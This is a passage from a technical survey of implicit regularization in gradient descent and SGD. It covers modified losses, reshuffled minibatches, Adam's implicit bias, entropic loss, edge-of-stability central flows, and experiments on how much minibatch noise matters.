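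θ₀ − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³

The η² term vanishes if f = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, the new flow is

θ′ = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)

The expression in brackets is the modified loss. One step of gradient descent differs from the gradient flow of the modified loss by order η³, and from the gradient flow of L by order η². Over a fixed training time, these errors accumulate to order η² and η, respectively. The order-2 SDE of Li, Tai and E has the same correction in its drift.

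For the quadratic loss L = ½hθ², the modified loss is ½h(1 + ηh/2)θ². The table gives the factor that multiplies θ in one step, or over a time η for the flows.

| ηh | Gradient descent | Flow of L | Flow of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |

At ηh = 0.1, the correction makes the error about 15 times smaller. Above ηh = 1, gradient descent jumps over the minimum at every step, which no one-dimensional flow can do. Adding higher powers of η does not fix this, because the full series gives the modified loss −log(1 − ηh)θ²/(2η), which becomes infinite at ηh = 1. Gradient descent diverges only above ηh = 2.

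### Gradient penalties in full-batch training

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this modified loss and proposed that it explains part of the benefit of large learning rates. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so minima of L remain minima, and the penalty cannot help a run escape a poor one. When the minima form a manifold, it can still change which one the run reaches.

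In the two-weight network with L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the squared gradient is 2L(w₁² + w₂²), and the modified loss is

L · (1 + (η/2)(w₁² + w₂²))

A larger η therefore favors smaller weights, which lie on the flatter part of the hyperbola. In Barrett and Dherin's simulations of this model, gradient descent at a moderate learning rate followed the modified flow more closely than the original flow and ended with smaller weights. The effect stops once the network fits the example.

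They also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the training set exactly, those trained with higher learning rates had smaller gradients, better test accuracy and more tolerance to random changes in the weights. This evidence is only correlational, because the learning rate affects more than the penalty. Larger networks also had smaller squared gradients, but Barrett and Dherin divided these by the number of weights, a factor that the modified loss does not contain.

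A more direct test is to add a multiple of ‖∇L‖² to the loss. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%.

### Reshuffled minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to an epoch of K minibatches. Let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of the k-th minibatch loss at the start of the epoch. The second step finds the gradient g₂ − ηH₂g₁ instead of g₂, because the first step has already moved the weights. Adding up all the steps gives

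θ_K = θ₀ − ηK∇L + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ + terms of order (Kη)³

where the sum covers all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. The first-order term does not depend on the order of the batches. If we average over all possible orders, each pair contributes half the time, and the sum becomes

½(K²H∇L − Σ Hₖgₖ)

The flow of L over the same time Kη already produces the first part. The second part is a step down the gradient of Σ‖gₖ‖², so the average path follows the flow of

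L + (η/4) · (1/K) Σ ‖gₖ‖²

For SGD, the modified loss penalizes the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients instead of the squared norm of the full gradient. Averaged over shuffles, this penalty is the sum of a full-gradient term, (η/4)‖∇L‖², and a noise term, (η/4)Tr C. When the batch is much smaller than the dataset, the linear scaling rule preserves the noise term but not the full-gradient term.

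The noise part matters only if Tr C varies with the weights. In the problem with targets −1 and +1, Tr C is the same everywhere, so the noise part has no effect. When Tr C does vary, the noise part favors weights at which the minibatch gradients agree. A minimum of L need not be a minimum of this modified loss unless the model fits every example.

When batches are drawn independently, the average of Hⱼgₖ for two different steps is H∇L, so only the full-gradient part of the penalty remains at this order. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) proves, without assuming that the Hessian's eigenvalues are bounded, that the average paths of the two sampling methods differ by an additional step on a regularizer. The derivation for reshuffling requires only gradient descent and a loss that adds up over batches, so it also extends to data whose examples influence each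 other. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to graph neural networks.

### Does the penalty explain the benefit of large steps?

Smith and colleagues tested this by training a small Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with a batch size of 32. With the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016. They then trained at the much smaller rate of 2⁻⁹ ≈ 0.002 and added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients. Test accuracy improved substantially and was highest at λ = 2⁻⁶, the same value as the best learning rate. With the penalty, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy, whereas without it the best rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best rate for training accuracy.

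The match between the best λ and the best learning rate is striking, but the theory does not strictly apply in this experiment because its derivation requires Kη to be small. With 50,000 images, K is about 1,560, so Kη is about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a small Kη is an extreme approximation.

An explicit penalty also changes the curvature that training can tolerate. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, note that full-batch gradient descent on (τ/4)‖∇L‖² + L diverges in a direction of curvature h if

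ηh(1 + τh/2) > 2

With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit on h falls from 200 to 78. In their small convolutional network, the largest curvature leveled off at 78. They suspect that this lower limit, rather than a better imitation of the large-step path, explains why gradient penalties improved test accuracy in some earlier full-batch experiments. For the settings of Smith and colleagues, the same formula lowers the full-batch limit from 1,024 to about 304, closer to the limit of 128 at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, so the Smith experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

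In another test, Smith and colleagues took n small steps of size η/n on each minibatch before moving to the next. To first order in η, this has the same SDE as ordinary SGD, but the penalty in the modified loss is n times smaller. With a larger Wide-ResNet and 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, although training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. This is evidence that the noise strength η/B alone does not determine performance. It also fits the curvature-limit explanation, since SGD with smaller steps can remain stable in sharper regions.

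### Following the exact batches

Averaging over batch orders hides what happens in a particular run. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derived a modified loss for n consecutive steps on known batches. The correction Σ Hⱼgₖ is not generally the gradient of any function of the weights. They solved this by holding the earlier gradients gₖ fixed at their values at the starting weights θ₀. For two steps, with L₁ and L₂ the losses on the two batches and L̄ their average, the result is

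L̄ + (η/2)‖∇L̄‖² − (η/2) ∇L₂(θ) · ∇L₁(θ₀)

The last term lowers the modified loss at weights where the second batch's gradient points in the same direction as the first batch's. It also favors longer gradients, but the squared-norm penalty opposes this. The approximation requires nη to be small, which is much easier for two steps than for an epoch. However, the modified loss changes with every new group of steps. Rosca and Deisenroth did not test the effect in experiments.

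### Momentum and Adam

With heavy-ball momentum, the modified loss for full-batch training is

L + (η/4) · (1 + β)/(1 − β)² · ‖∇L‖²

At β = 0.9, this penalty is 19 times as strong as for plain gradient descent with the same effective learning rate, η/(1 − β). Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that the penalty matters with momentum even if it is negligible without momentum.

For Adam, the correction usually has the opposite sign. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, showed that if the gradients are large compared with the stabilizing constant ε, full-batch Adam approximately follows a sign-based flow with the modified loss

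L + (η/2) [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. At the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980, so the correction resists the reduction of the gradient. The reason is that Adam divides by a running average that still contains old gradients. When gradients are shrinking, this average is too large and the steps are too short. If ε is large compared with the gradients, which can happen late in training, the correction becomes the ordinary penalty for momentum.

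They trained a ResNet-50, simpler convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Raising β₂ increased the gradient norm and lowered test accuracy, while raising β₁ did the reverse. They suggest that this partly explains why adaptive optimizers often do worse than SGD on new data, but acknowledge that Adam often does better for transformers. The theorem assumes bounded derivatives up to fourth order, and its error bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The expansion also assumes that gradients change slowly over the optimizer's memory, about 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) covers the minibatch case.

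### The entropic loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from one step on one minibatch with loss L̂. To second order in η, the step follows the flow of L̂ + (η/4)‖∇L̂‖². Averaging this expression over minibatches gives the entropic loss:

L + (η/4)⟨‖∇L̂‖²⟩ = L + (η/4) Tr M

They call the penalty an entropy by analogy with thermodynamics, because it measures how far a step is from reversible. The entropic loss equals the modified loss of Smith and colleagues averaged over shuffles. But for independent batches, averaging the losses is not the same as averaging the paths. The noise then acts through the spread of the weights, which takes many steps to build up.

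The penalty breaks rescaling symmetries, so the entropic loss prefers one point among all the equivalent networks. For two layers i and j of a network of rectified linear units, each minimum satisfies

η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 2λ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

where Gᵢ is the average squared minibatch gradient of layer i, Wᵢ its weight matrix and λ the weight decay. Without weight decay this is the noise balance described earlier, with M in place of C. In a two-layer network trained on MNIST images with labels from another network, the gradients became more balanced as the penalty fell, while the balance was unrelated to the training loss.

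Ziyin and colleagues used the entropic loss to study the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different models develop similar internal representations. In a deep linear network, multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so nearly all minima of L have unrelated representations. They proved that when any two sufficiently wide deep linear networks are trained on differently transformed versions of the same data, every hidden layer of one equals every hidden layer of the other at the global minimum of the entropic loss, up to a rotation and a change of scale. The theorem assumes no weight decay and takes the limit of small η. With weight decay alone, the agreement disappears.

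In their experiment, two six-layer networks trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images became almost perfectly aligned in every pair of layers. They also found positive alignment between layers of two vision transformers of different sizes, both pretrained on ImageNet. The second result is weak evidence for the mechanism, since similar data and tasks could also produce similar representations. The theorem also concerns the global minimum, which training may not reach.

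As with noise balance, the entropic minimum need not be the flattest when some outputs are noisier than others. For a two-layer linear network that copies two uncorrelated inputs, with label noise of variance 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other, their formula gives a Hessian trace of 18.7 at the entropic minimum, compared with 8 at the flattest. In a regression experiment of this kind, the curvature at the end of training followed the theory up to about the stability limit. But in one run the curvature later kept rising and the penalty rose with it, which the first-order entropic loss cannot explain.

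### The edge of stability

Higher-order effects become important near ηh = 2, which neural networks often reach during training. Full-batch gradient descent tends to increase the largest Hessian eigenvalue S until it reaches 2/η. The weights then oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the loss rises for a while. Training does not diverge, because S falls again and stays close to 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability.

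Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent with both flows for a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. While S was below 2/η, the flow of L approximated gradient descent well, and the flow of the modified loss was slightly more accurate. At the edge of stability, both flows moved far from gradient descent's path.

An oscillation of variance s² along the top eigenvector adds an average force of −½s²∇S, which pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Noise causes the drift along a manifold of minima in much the same way.

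For example, take the loss L = ½yx² − ay with weights x and y and a small positive constant a. The curvature along x is y, and near x = 0 the loss falls as y grows. Starting there, gradient flow on either L or the modified loss increases y without limit. In gradient descent, any displacement in x grows once y exceeds 2/η, and the resulting oscillation pushes y down. This balances the upward push from the −ay term when y = 2/η and x alternates between √(2a) and −√(2a). For η = 0.01 and a = 0.02, this gives y = 200 and x = ±0.2.

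### Central flows

A central flow is a differential equation for the average path, with the oscillations smoothed out. When one eigenvalue has reached the limit, it is

θ′ = −∇L − ½s²∇S, with s² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖²

This value of s² keeps S exactly at 2/η. In the example above, the formula gives s² = 2a, as it should. The equation is equivalent to removing from the gradient the component that would change S. With several eigenvalues at the limit, a covariance matrix Σ replaces s², and the penalty becomes ½Tr(ΣH), with Σ held fixed when taking the gradient. Below the limit, the oscillations vanish and the central flow is gradient flow.

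In this picture, the learning rate sets the speed of training and limits the curvature of the regions that training can enter. The loss along the central flow never rises, even though the loss of gradient descent does. The difference between the two losses is about Tr Σ/η on average, which is 4 in the example.

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and a recurrent network, using small image and number-sorting datasets. The flows generally stayed close to gradient descent's weights and predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations. They were less accurate at high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss and in networks with rectified linear units.

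They also derived a central flow for RMSprop, which moves toward regions of lower curvature where the optimizer can take larger steps. Cattaneo and colleagues predict that Adam with typical settings is biased toward steeper regions, but their expansion assumes that the optimizer moves smoothly, without the oscillations that drive the central flow.

The derivation of central flows is not rigorous and covers only full-batch training without momentum. Computing a central flow is feasible only for small networks. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether SGD oscillates around any deterministic path.

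## Stationarity and modified losses compared on the same problems

The theories described so far predict different things. A stationary distribution gives the range of weights that a run visits once it has forgotten its starting point. The drift calculations give a slow movement along a connected set of minima. A modified loss gives a corrected average path from a known starting point, with no spread around it. The theories also rest on different assumptions, with K again the number of steps per epoch:

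| Theory | What it predicts | Batches | Time covered | Step size | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact covariance | Spread around a quadratic minimum | Independent | Unlimited | η below 2/(largest curvature) | Any finite covariance |
| SDE | Distribution of the weights | Independent | Order 1/η steps, or unlimited if the loss is strongly convex | Small | Covariance C |
| Drift on the manifold | Movement between equal minima | Independent | Order 1/η² steps | Tending to zero | Covariance C near the manifold |
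| Modified loss for reshuffling | Average path | Reshuffled each epoch | One epoch at a time | Kη small | Any |
| Entropic loss | Preferred point among equal minima | Each batch corrected separately | Long run, without a convergence proof | Small | Second moment M |

### A sharp quadratic minimum

A single weight with loss 5θ² has curvature h = 10. If the gradient noise has variance 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the exact covariance formula of Liu and colleagues gives the weight a stationary variance of 0.01, and the SDE gives 0.005.

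The SDE of order 2 adds (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss in the drift and leaves the noise unchanged. The added term raises the effective curvature from 10 to 15, which lowers the variance to 0.0033. Correcting the drift alone therefore moves the variance in the wrong direction. The modified loss without noise has its minimum at zero and predicts no spread.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, calculated the distributions for several SDEs on quadratic losses. At η = 0.1 and noise variance 1, their formulas and the exact covariance give these stationary variances:

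| Equation | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0526 | 0.0133 | 0.0100 |
| SDE | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| SDE with the modified loss in the drift | 0.0476 | 0.0080 | 0.0033 |
| SDE with all powers of η in the drift | 0.0475 | 0.0072 | 0 (limit) |
| SDE with drift and noise corrected | 0.0526 | 0.0133 | undefined |

These numbers are consistent with the theorem that the corrected SDE approximates SGD to order 2. For small η the exact variance is ηc/(2h) + η²c/4, where c is the noise variance. The plain SDE omits the η² term, and the corrected SDE subtracts it instead of adding it. Both errors are therefore of order η², but the corrected SDE's error is twice as large. Its advantage is that it follows the average path more closely than the plain SDE does.

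An error bound that holds for all times does not change this. In *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations*, Bréhier, Dambrine and En-Nebbazi (2024) proved such a bound, of order η², assuming Gaussian noise and a modified loss that is strongly convex for every small enough η. The quadratic example satisfies both conditions, and an error of η²c/2 is within the bound. They also found that their order-2 result reduces the estimated computation only if the noise dies out fast enough during training.

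The noise needs its own correction because SGD adds it all at the end of each step. An SDE adds noise continuously, so the pull towards the minimum removes part of it before the step is over. At h = 5, the SDE of Li, Shen and colleagues has a pull 1.39 times as strong as the plain SDE's and a noise covariance 1.85 times as large. With Gaussian noise, this SDE reproduces SGD's distribution exactly on a quadratic loss if H and C commute and no curvature equals 1/η. The equation breaks down at 1/η, which is the curvature in the sharp example, and above 1/η its solution has to take complex values.

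They also proved that SGD may have no matching linear SDE at any step size if C does not have full rank and its eigenvectors differ from those of H. After one SGD step from a fixed starting point, the weights have covariance η²C, which is confined to the noisy directions. In an SDE, however, the drift immediately spreads the noise into other directions.

Replacing C with the second-moment matrix M, as Ignashin and colleagues suggest, corrects the variance but not the shape of the distribution. At h = 10 the SDE's stationary density is proportional to (1 + 100θ²)⁻², whose tails are so heavy that the average of θ⁴ is infinite, whereas SGD's stationary distribution is Gaussian if the noise is Gaussian.

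The modified loss can have a minimum where the original loss has a saddle. The loss ½(x² − y²) has a saddle at the origin, but when η is above 2, the added term (η/4)‖∇L‖² outweighs the downward curvature in y, so the origin is a minimum of the modified loss. In simulations by Li, Shen and colleagues at η = 2.1, SGD left the saddle while the SDE with the modified loss stayed near it.

### The hyperbola with label noise

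On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, the theories agree. Let the input be 1 and the target 1 + ε, with fresh label noise ε of variance 1 and a batch of one. The loss here is (w₁w₂ − 1 − ε)², without the factor ½ used earlier, so the gradients are twice as large. Each of three calculations gives the decay of the imbalance w₁² − w₂² on the hyperbola:

- **SGD.** A step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁w₂. Here g = −2ε, so g² averages 4 and the factor averages 1 − 4η².
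- **The SDE.** The gradient noise has variance 4w₂² for the first weight and 4w₁² for the second. The imbalance therefore changes at the rate η(4w₂² − 4w₁²), and a step of length η multiplies it by 1 − 4η² to leading order.
- **The entropic loss.** The average squared gradient is 4(w₁² + w₂²), so the added term is η(w₁² + w₂²). Its gradient shrinks the imbalance at the rate 4η, and the gradient of L does not affect the imbalance. One step again gives a factor of 1 − 4η².

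At η = 0.01, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in 2,500 steps, four times as fast as when the loss includes the factor ½.

The agreement holds only to leading order. With finite steps, jitter across the hyperbola adds to the prediction error, which increases the average of g². When the jitter is small, this multiplies the decay rate by 1/(1 − η(w₁² + w₂²)), which is 1.02 near (1, 1) and 1.19 at (4, ¼) for η = 0.01. Neither the SDE nor the entropic loss includes this correction, although the SDE, unlike the entropic loss, does describe the jitter itself.

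### When the two drifts agree

In general, the jitter across a manifold of minima produces an average force of −½Tr(Σ ∂ₜH) along a direction t of the manifold. The full gradient vanishes on the manifold, so M = C there and the entropic loss produces a force of −(η/4) ∂ₜTr C. If C = cH with the same constant c everywhere, both forces equal −(ηc/4) ∂ₜTr H by the Lyapunov equation.

The entropic loss and the jitter force can give different predictions when C = cH and c varies. Suppose a dataset has two examples with losses ½y² + xy and ½y² − xy. The training loss is ½y², so every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and all the minima have the same curvature. At these points the gradient noise acts only on y and has variance x², so C = x²H. The entropic loss contains the term (η/4)x², which predicts that x is multiplied by 1 − η²/2 at each step. But the jitter force is zero because H is the same everywhere.

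The jitter calculation is right when the draws are independent. The gradient for x is then +y or −y with equal probability, whatever the current value of y, so the average of x never changes.

Noise of equal strength in every direction is another exception. The entropic term is then constant along the manifold, so it favors no minimum, but the general drift formula of Li, Wang and Arora still gives a drift towards minima where the product of the non-zero curvatures is smaller.

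A rescaling symmetry guarantees agreement even if C is not proportional to H. Suppose that changing the weights from θ to θ + δAθ, for a symmetric matrix A and a small number δ, leaves every example's loss unchanged. Along this direction the Hessian changes at the rate −(AH + HA), and the noise covariance at −(AC + CA). The jitter force is then

½Tr(A(HΣ + ΣH)) = (η/2)Tr(AC)

by the Lyapunov equation. The entropic force is −(η/4) times −2Tr(AC), which is the same.

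### Learning the identity function

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the entropic loss on a problem where they could calculate its minima. They trained a linear network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The network computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, and its target is x plus label noise. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, and researchers originally gave this as a reason for using residual connections. But for any invertible V₁ = I + W₁, setting I + W₂ = V₁⁻¹ solves the task equally well.

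The inputs were Gaussian with covariance I in d dimensions, every batch was fresh, and the noise had variance νᵢ in output i, averaging 1 over the outputs. On the manifold of solutions, the entropic term is

(ηd/B) [Tr G + Tr(Σ_ε G⁻¹)], with G = V₁ᵀV₁

where Σ_ε is the covariance of the label noise. Along a noise direction with variance ν, an eigenvalue g of G contributes g + ν/g, which is smallest at g = √ν. The singular values of V₁ are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they equal ν^¼. This is the fourth-root law. A noise variance 16 times as large only doubles the singular value. The entropic loss does not determine how the hidden layer is rotated.

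If the noise is equally strong in all outputs, V₁ should be a rotation or reflection. In 16 runs with d = 16, the learned layers were close to such matrices but generally not to the identity. Weight decay removed this freedom and brought the layers close to the identity, except in some runs from larger initial weights. Those runs ended near a reflection because V₁ can change the sign of its determinant on the manifold only by passing through a matrix with no inverse.

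With unequal noise, the learned singular values closely followed the fourth-root law. Arditi and colleagues also tested nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with noise variances differing by up to a factor of 100. The time-averaged matrix G differed from the prediction by 0.5% to 4.8%, compared with 58.5% for the zero-weight solution. Smaller learning rates and larger batches improved the agreement. If one output has no noise, the entropic term has no minimum on the manifold and keeps falling as V₁ shrinks in that direction and the other layer grows.

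Weight decay pulls each singular value towards 1. If the penalty is γ times the squared length of the residual weights, the predicted singular value a minimizes

(ηd/B)(a² + ν/a²) + γ[(a − 1)² + (1/a − 1)²]

For ν = 4 and γ = ηd/B, this gives a = 1.31, compared with 1.41 without weight decay. No finite amount of weight decay brings a to 1 unless ν = 1. The trained networks closely matched the predicted values at each strength tested.

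In a three-layer network, unequal noise makes the singular values unequal only in the outer layers. Let b be the cube root of the average of √νᵢ. The first layer has singular values ν^¼/√b, the last has ν^(−¼)/√b, and every singular value of the middle layer equals b. The maps from the input to the two hidden layers both contain the factor Σ_ε^¼, which cancels in the layer between them. Experiments with three, four and five layers supported this prediction.

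Changing only the parametrization changes the outcome. If each W is a product of two trainable matrices, W = A₁A₂, the network can represent the same functions, but the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor. Every example's gradient therefore vanishes when both factors are zero. Zero is then the only minimum of the entropic term on the manifold, for any label noise that affects every output. Chen and colleagues call this attraction to zero stochastic collapse.

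Arditi and colleagues measured the size of the residual contributions relative to the input, summed over both layers, after 800,000 steps without weight decay. With equal noise in all outputs, this ratio was 0.0016 for factored weights and 0.91 for ordinary weights. Networks with rectified linear units, which the theory does not cover, had ratios of 0.0028 and 0.87. All these networks had learned the identity to within 1%.

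The prediction was less accurate when the covariances of the inputs and the label noise did not commute. In two dimensions, Arditi and colleagues gave each covariance one high-variance and one low-variance direction, with a variance ratio of 3, 5 or 10, and compared aligned axes with axes at 45°. The learned G was further from the prediction at 45°, and the gap was larger at higher ratios. The gap remained when they reduced η from 0.02 to 0.005 and trained proportionally longer, and they leave its cause open.

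The jitter force suggests an explanation. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged, and it corresponds to an antisymmetric matrix A. Along this direction the Hessian changes at the rate AH − HA, so the jitter force is

½Tr(A(ΣH − HΣ))

The entropic force is zero because a rotation does not change Tr C. The jitter force is also zero if C and H commute, as they do at the predicted solution when the input and noise covariances commute. If C and H do not commute, the stationary state around each minimum has a probability current, and the jitter can rotate the hidden layer.

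For slightly misaligned covariances in two dimensions, a first-order calculation gives a non-zero force whenever the noise variances differ. In weight space, the direction that rotates the hidden layer is generally not perpendicular to the directions that stretch it, so this force also changes G. Since both forces are proportional to η, the mismatch should persist at small learning rates, as Arditi and colleagues observed. This argument predicts a mismatch but does not show that the force accounts for its measured size.

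### Noise that favors sharper solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, used the entropic loss to calculate which curvature SGD should select in a deep linear network. On the manifold of minima, the trace of the Hessian adds up the squared gradients of all the outputs equally, while the entropic term weights each output by its noise variance. An output with little noise can therefore have a large curvature and add little to the entropic term, so the minimum of the entropic loss need not be the flattest one. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theorems about label noise and flatness assume a single output, so they don't cover noise that differs between outputs.

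Their formula gives a unique Hessian trace at the selected minimum, regardless of initialization. Training therefore sharpens the network if it starts flatter than this value and flattens it if it starts sharper. Depth has little effect on the ratio of this trace to the smallest possible one. In the earlier example of a network that copies two inputs, with noise variances of 1 and 0.01, the ratio rises only from 2.3 with two layers to 2.9 with ten. More unequal noise can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

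They also trained multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers on regression and classification. In all of them, more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions, up to a plateau that they attribute to limited training time. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. This is good evidence that gradient noise caused the sharpening, because the progressive sharpening that leads to the edge of stability also occurs in full-batch training.

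Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may sharpen for the same reason, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this. Their formula gives the minimum of the entropic loss to first order in η, so it does not describe how training reaches that minimum. It also covers cases where the covariances of the inputs and the label noise are misaligned, and experiments by Arditi and colleagues show that the entropic loss can be inaccurate in such cases.

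### Reshuffled batches

Switching from independent draws to reshuffling can change which theory is correct. In the example with losses ½y² + xy and ½y² − xy, suppose SGD uses each example once per epoch, in random order. Starting near y = 0, the step on the first loss moves y by −ηx, and the step on the second then moves x by ηy = −η²x. The opposite order gives the same change in x. An epoch of two steps therefore multiplies the average of x by 1 − η². The modified loss predicts exactly this decay, which does not occur with independent draws.

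The difference comes from the correlation between batches. After an example pushes y in one direction, the next example in the epoch is more likely to be of the opposite kind, so its gradient for x is correlated with the current y. The jitter calculation omits this correlation because it assumes independent noise at each step.

The size of the effect depends on K, the number of steps per epoch. Suppose the same example has curvature h in the y-direction and many copies of both losses, so that an epoch is long. The pull towards y = 0 erases earlier pushes within about 1/(ηh) steps. The decay of x matches the modified loss if that time is much longer than an epoch, but is slower by a factor of about ηhK/2 if it is much shorter. With η = 0.01, h = 1 and K = 1,000, the actual decay is 18% of the predicted one. The condition of Smith and colleagues that Kη be small matters here because, when an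 epoch is long, reshuffled batches act almost as if they were independent in sharp directions.

The two earlier problems are less sensitive to reshuffling. In the sharp quadratic problem, each step erases the effect of the previous one, so if the noise comes from two examples with gradient errors of +1 and −1, the variance is 0.01 with or without reshuffling. On the hyperbola, if two fixed examples with targets 0 and 2 replace the fresh label noise, every step still shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about 4η², regardless of the order of the examples. But reshuffling nearly cancels the jitter across the hyperbola, so a force calculated from the measured jitter would be much too small. The rest of the force comes from the correlation between successive batches.

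With independent draws and a fixed number of steps per epoch, the variance of the weights is of order η and the bias in their average path is of order η². Smith and colleagues argue that with reshuffling both first appear at order η², and they expect the variance to matter less than theories of independent sampling imply. They give a sequence of batches that removes the variance at this order, in which an epoch in any order is followed by the same batches in reverse. For small enough Kη, a single run with this sequence follows the flow of the modified loss.

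## How much minibatch noise matters in practical training

The theories describe which solutions SGD tends to reach, but not whether those solutions perform better on new data. Researchers test this by training without the noise, or by matching the noise between runs, and comparing the results. The outcome depends largely on whether training reuses its data.

### Full-batch training on CIFAR-10

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without minibatches. Their SGD baseline used a batch size of 128, momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.1. It reached 95.70% validation accuracy after 300 epochs, or 117,000 steps. With the same settings, full-batch gradient descent took only 300 steps and reached 75.42%. They then closed the gap in stages, each keeping the earlier changes:

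| Full-batch training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a peak learning rate of 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| With a peak learning rate of 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length, which limits the damage when the loss spikes. The penalty comes from the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, here computed over fixed groups of 32 images.

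Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-percentage-point gap. These changes mainly help the optimizer make progress, and they brought the full-batch run to a training loss similar to SGD's. An implicit bias therefore has to explain only about the last two points. The penalty and the higher learning rate together closed this remaining gap, but doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the penalty to SGD changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points, as expected if SGD already had a similar implicit penalty.

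The experiment does not show that SGD's implicit penalty has the size the theory predicts, because the explicit penalty used the full-batch run's learning rate, which peaked at eight times SGD's. Computing the penalty also requires separate gradients for small groups of images, so the experiment removes the randomness of minibatches but keeps the information about how their gradients differ.

These runs still used random image flips and crops. Without this augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. On a fixed dataset of ten augmented copies of CIFAR-10, the fully deterministic method reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. The full-batch settings also matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, but were half a point worse on VGG-16.

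SGD does not need a random batch order. When Geiping and colleagues used the same batches in the same order every epoch, accuracy fell only to 95.25%. The drop nearly disappeared with a normalization method that does not depend on the batch, so most of it came from batch normalization.

### One pass over fresh data

When training makes many passes over a fixed dataset, a bias toward some of the solutions that fit the data can change performance on new data. When every batch is fresh, SGD minimizes the expected loss on new data, so the model cannot overfit and all global minima of that loss predict equally well on average. Noise could still lead a run to a better or worse region, because the loss is not convex. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay can help in this setting, so a bias can matter even without overfitting.

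They compared the two kinds of training on three pairs of models and data:

- a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images
- a ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, on ImageNet
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the web text collection C4

The experiments with reused data used subsets of 50,000 images, 128,000 images and about 100 million tokens. ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so ten epochs with data augmentation approximated fresh data.

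Minibatch noise helped only when the training data were reused. With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower test loss after any given number of steps. With reused data, the curves at first followed those for fresh data, but then the large-batch runs levelled off and the noisier runs overtook them.

Vyas and colleagues also changed the noise during training by switching GPT-2-small from a batch size of 64 to 512 after 60% of a run, keeping Adam's learning rate fixed. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted to a later time. The opposite switch quickly raised the loss to the level of a noisy run.

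Vyas and colleagues also compared the models' predictions, using the average difference between their output probabilities. After the noise dropped, a model differed from a low-noise model at the same loss about as much as two independent low-noise runs differed from each other. They conclude that SGD on fresh data roughly follows the path of gradient descent, and that noise only slows it down.

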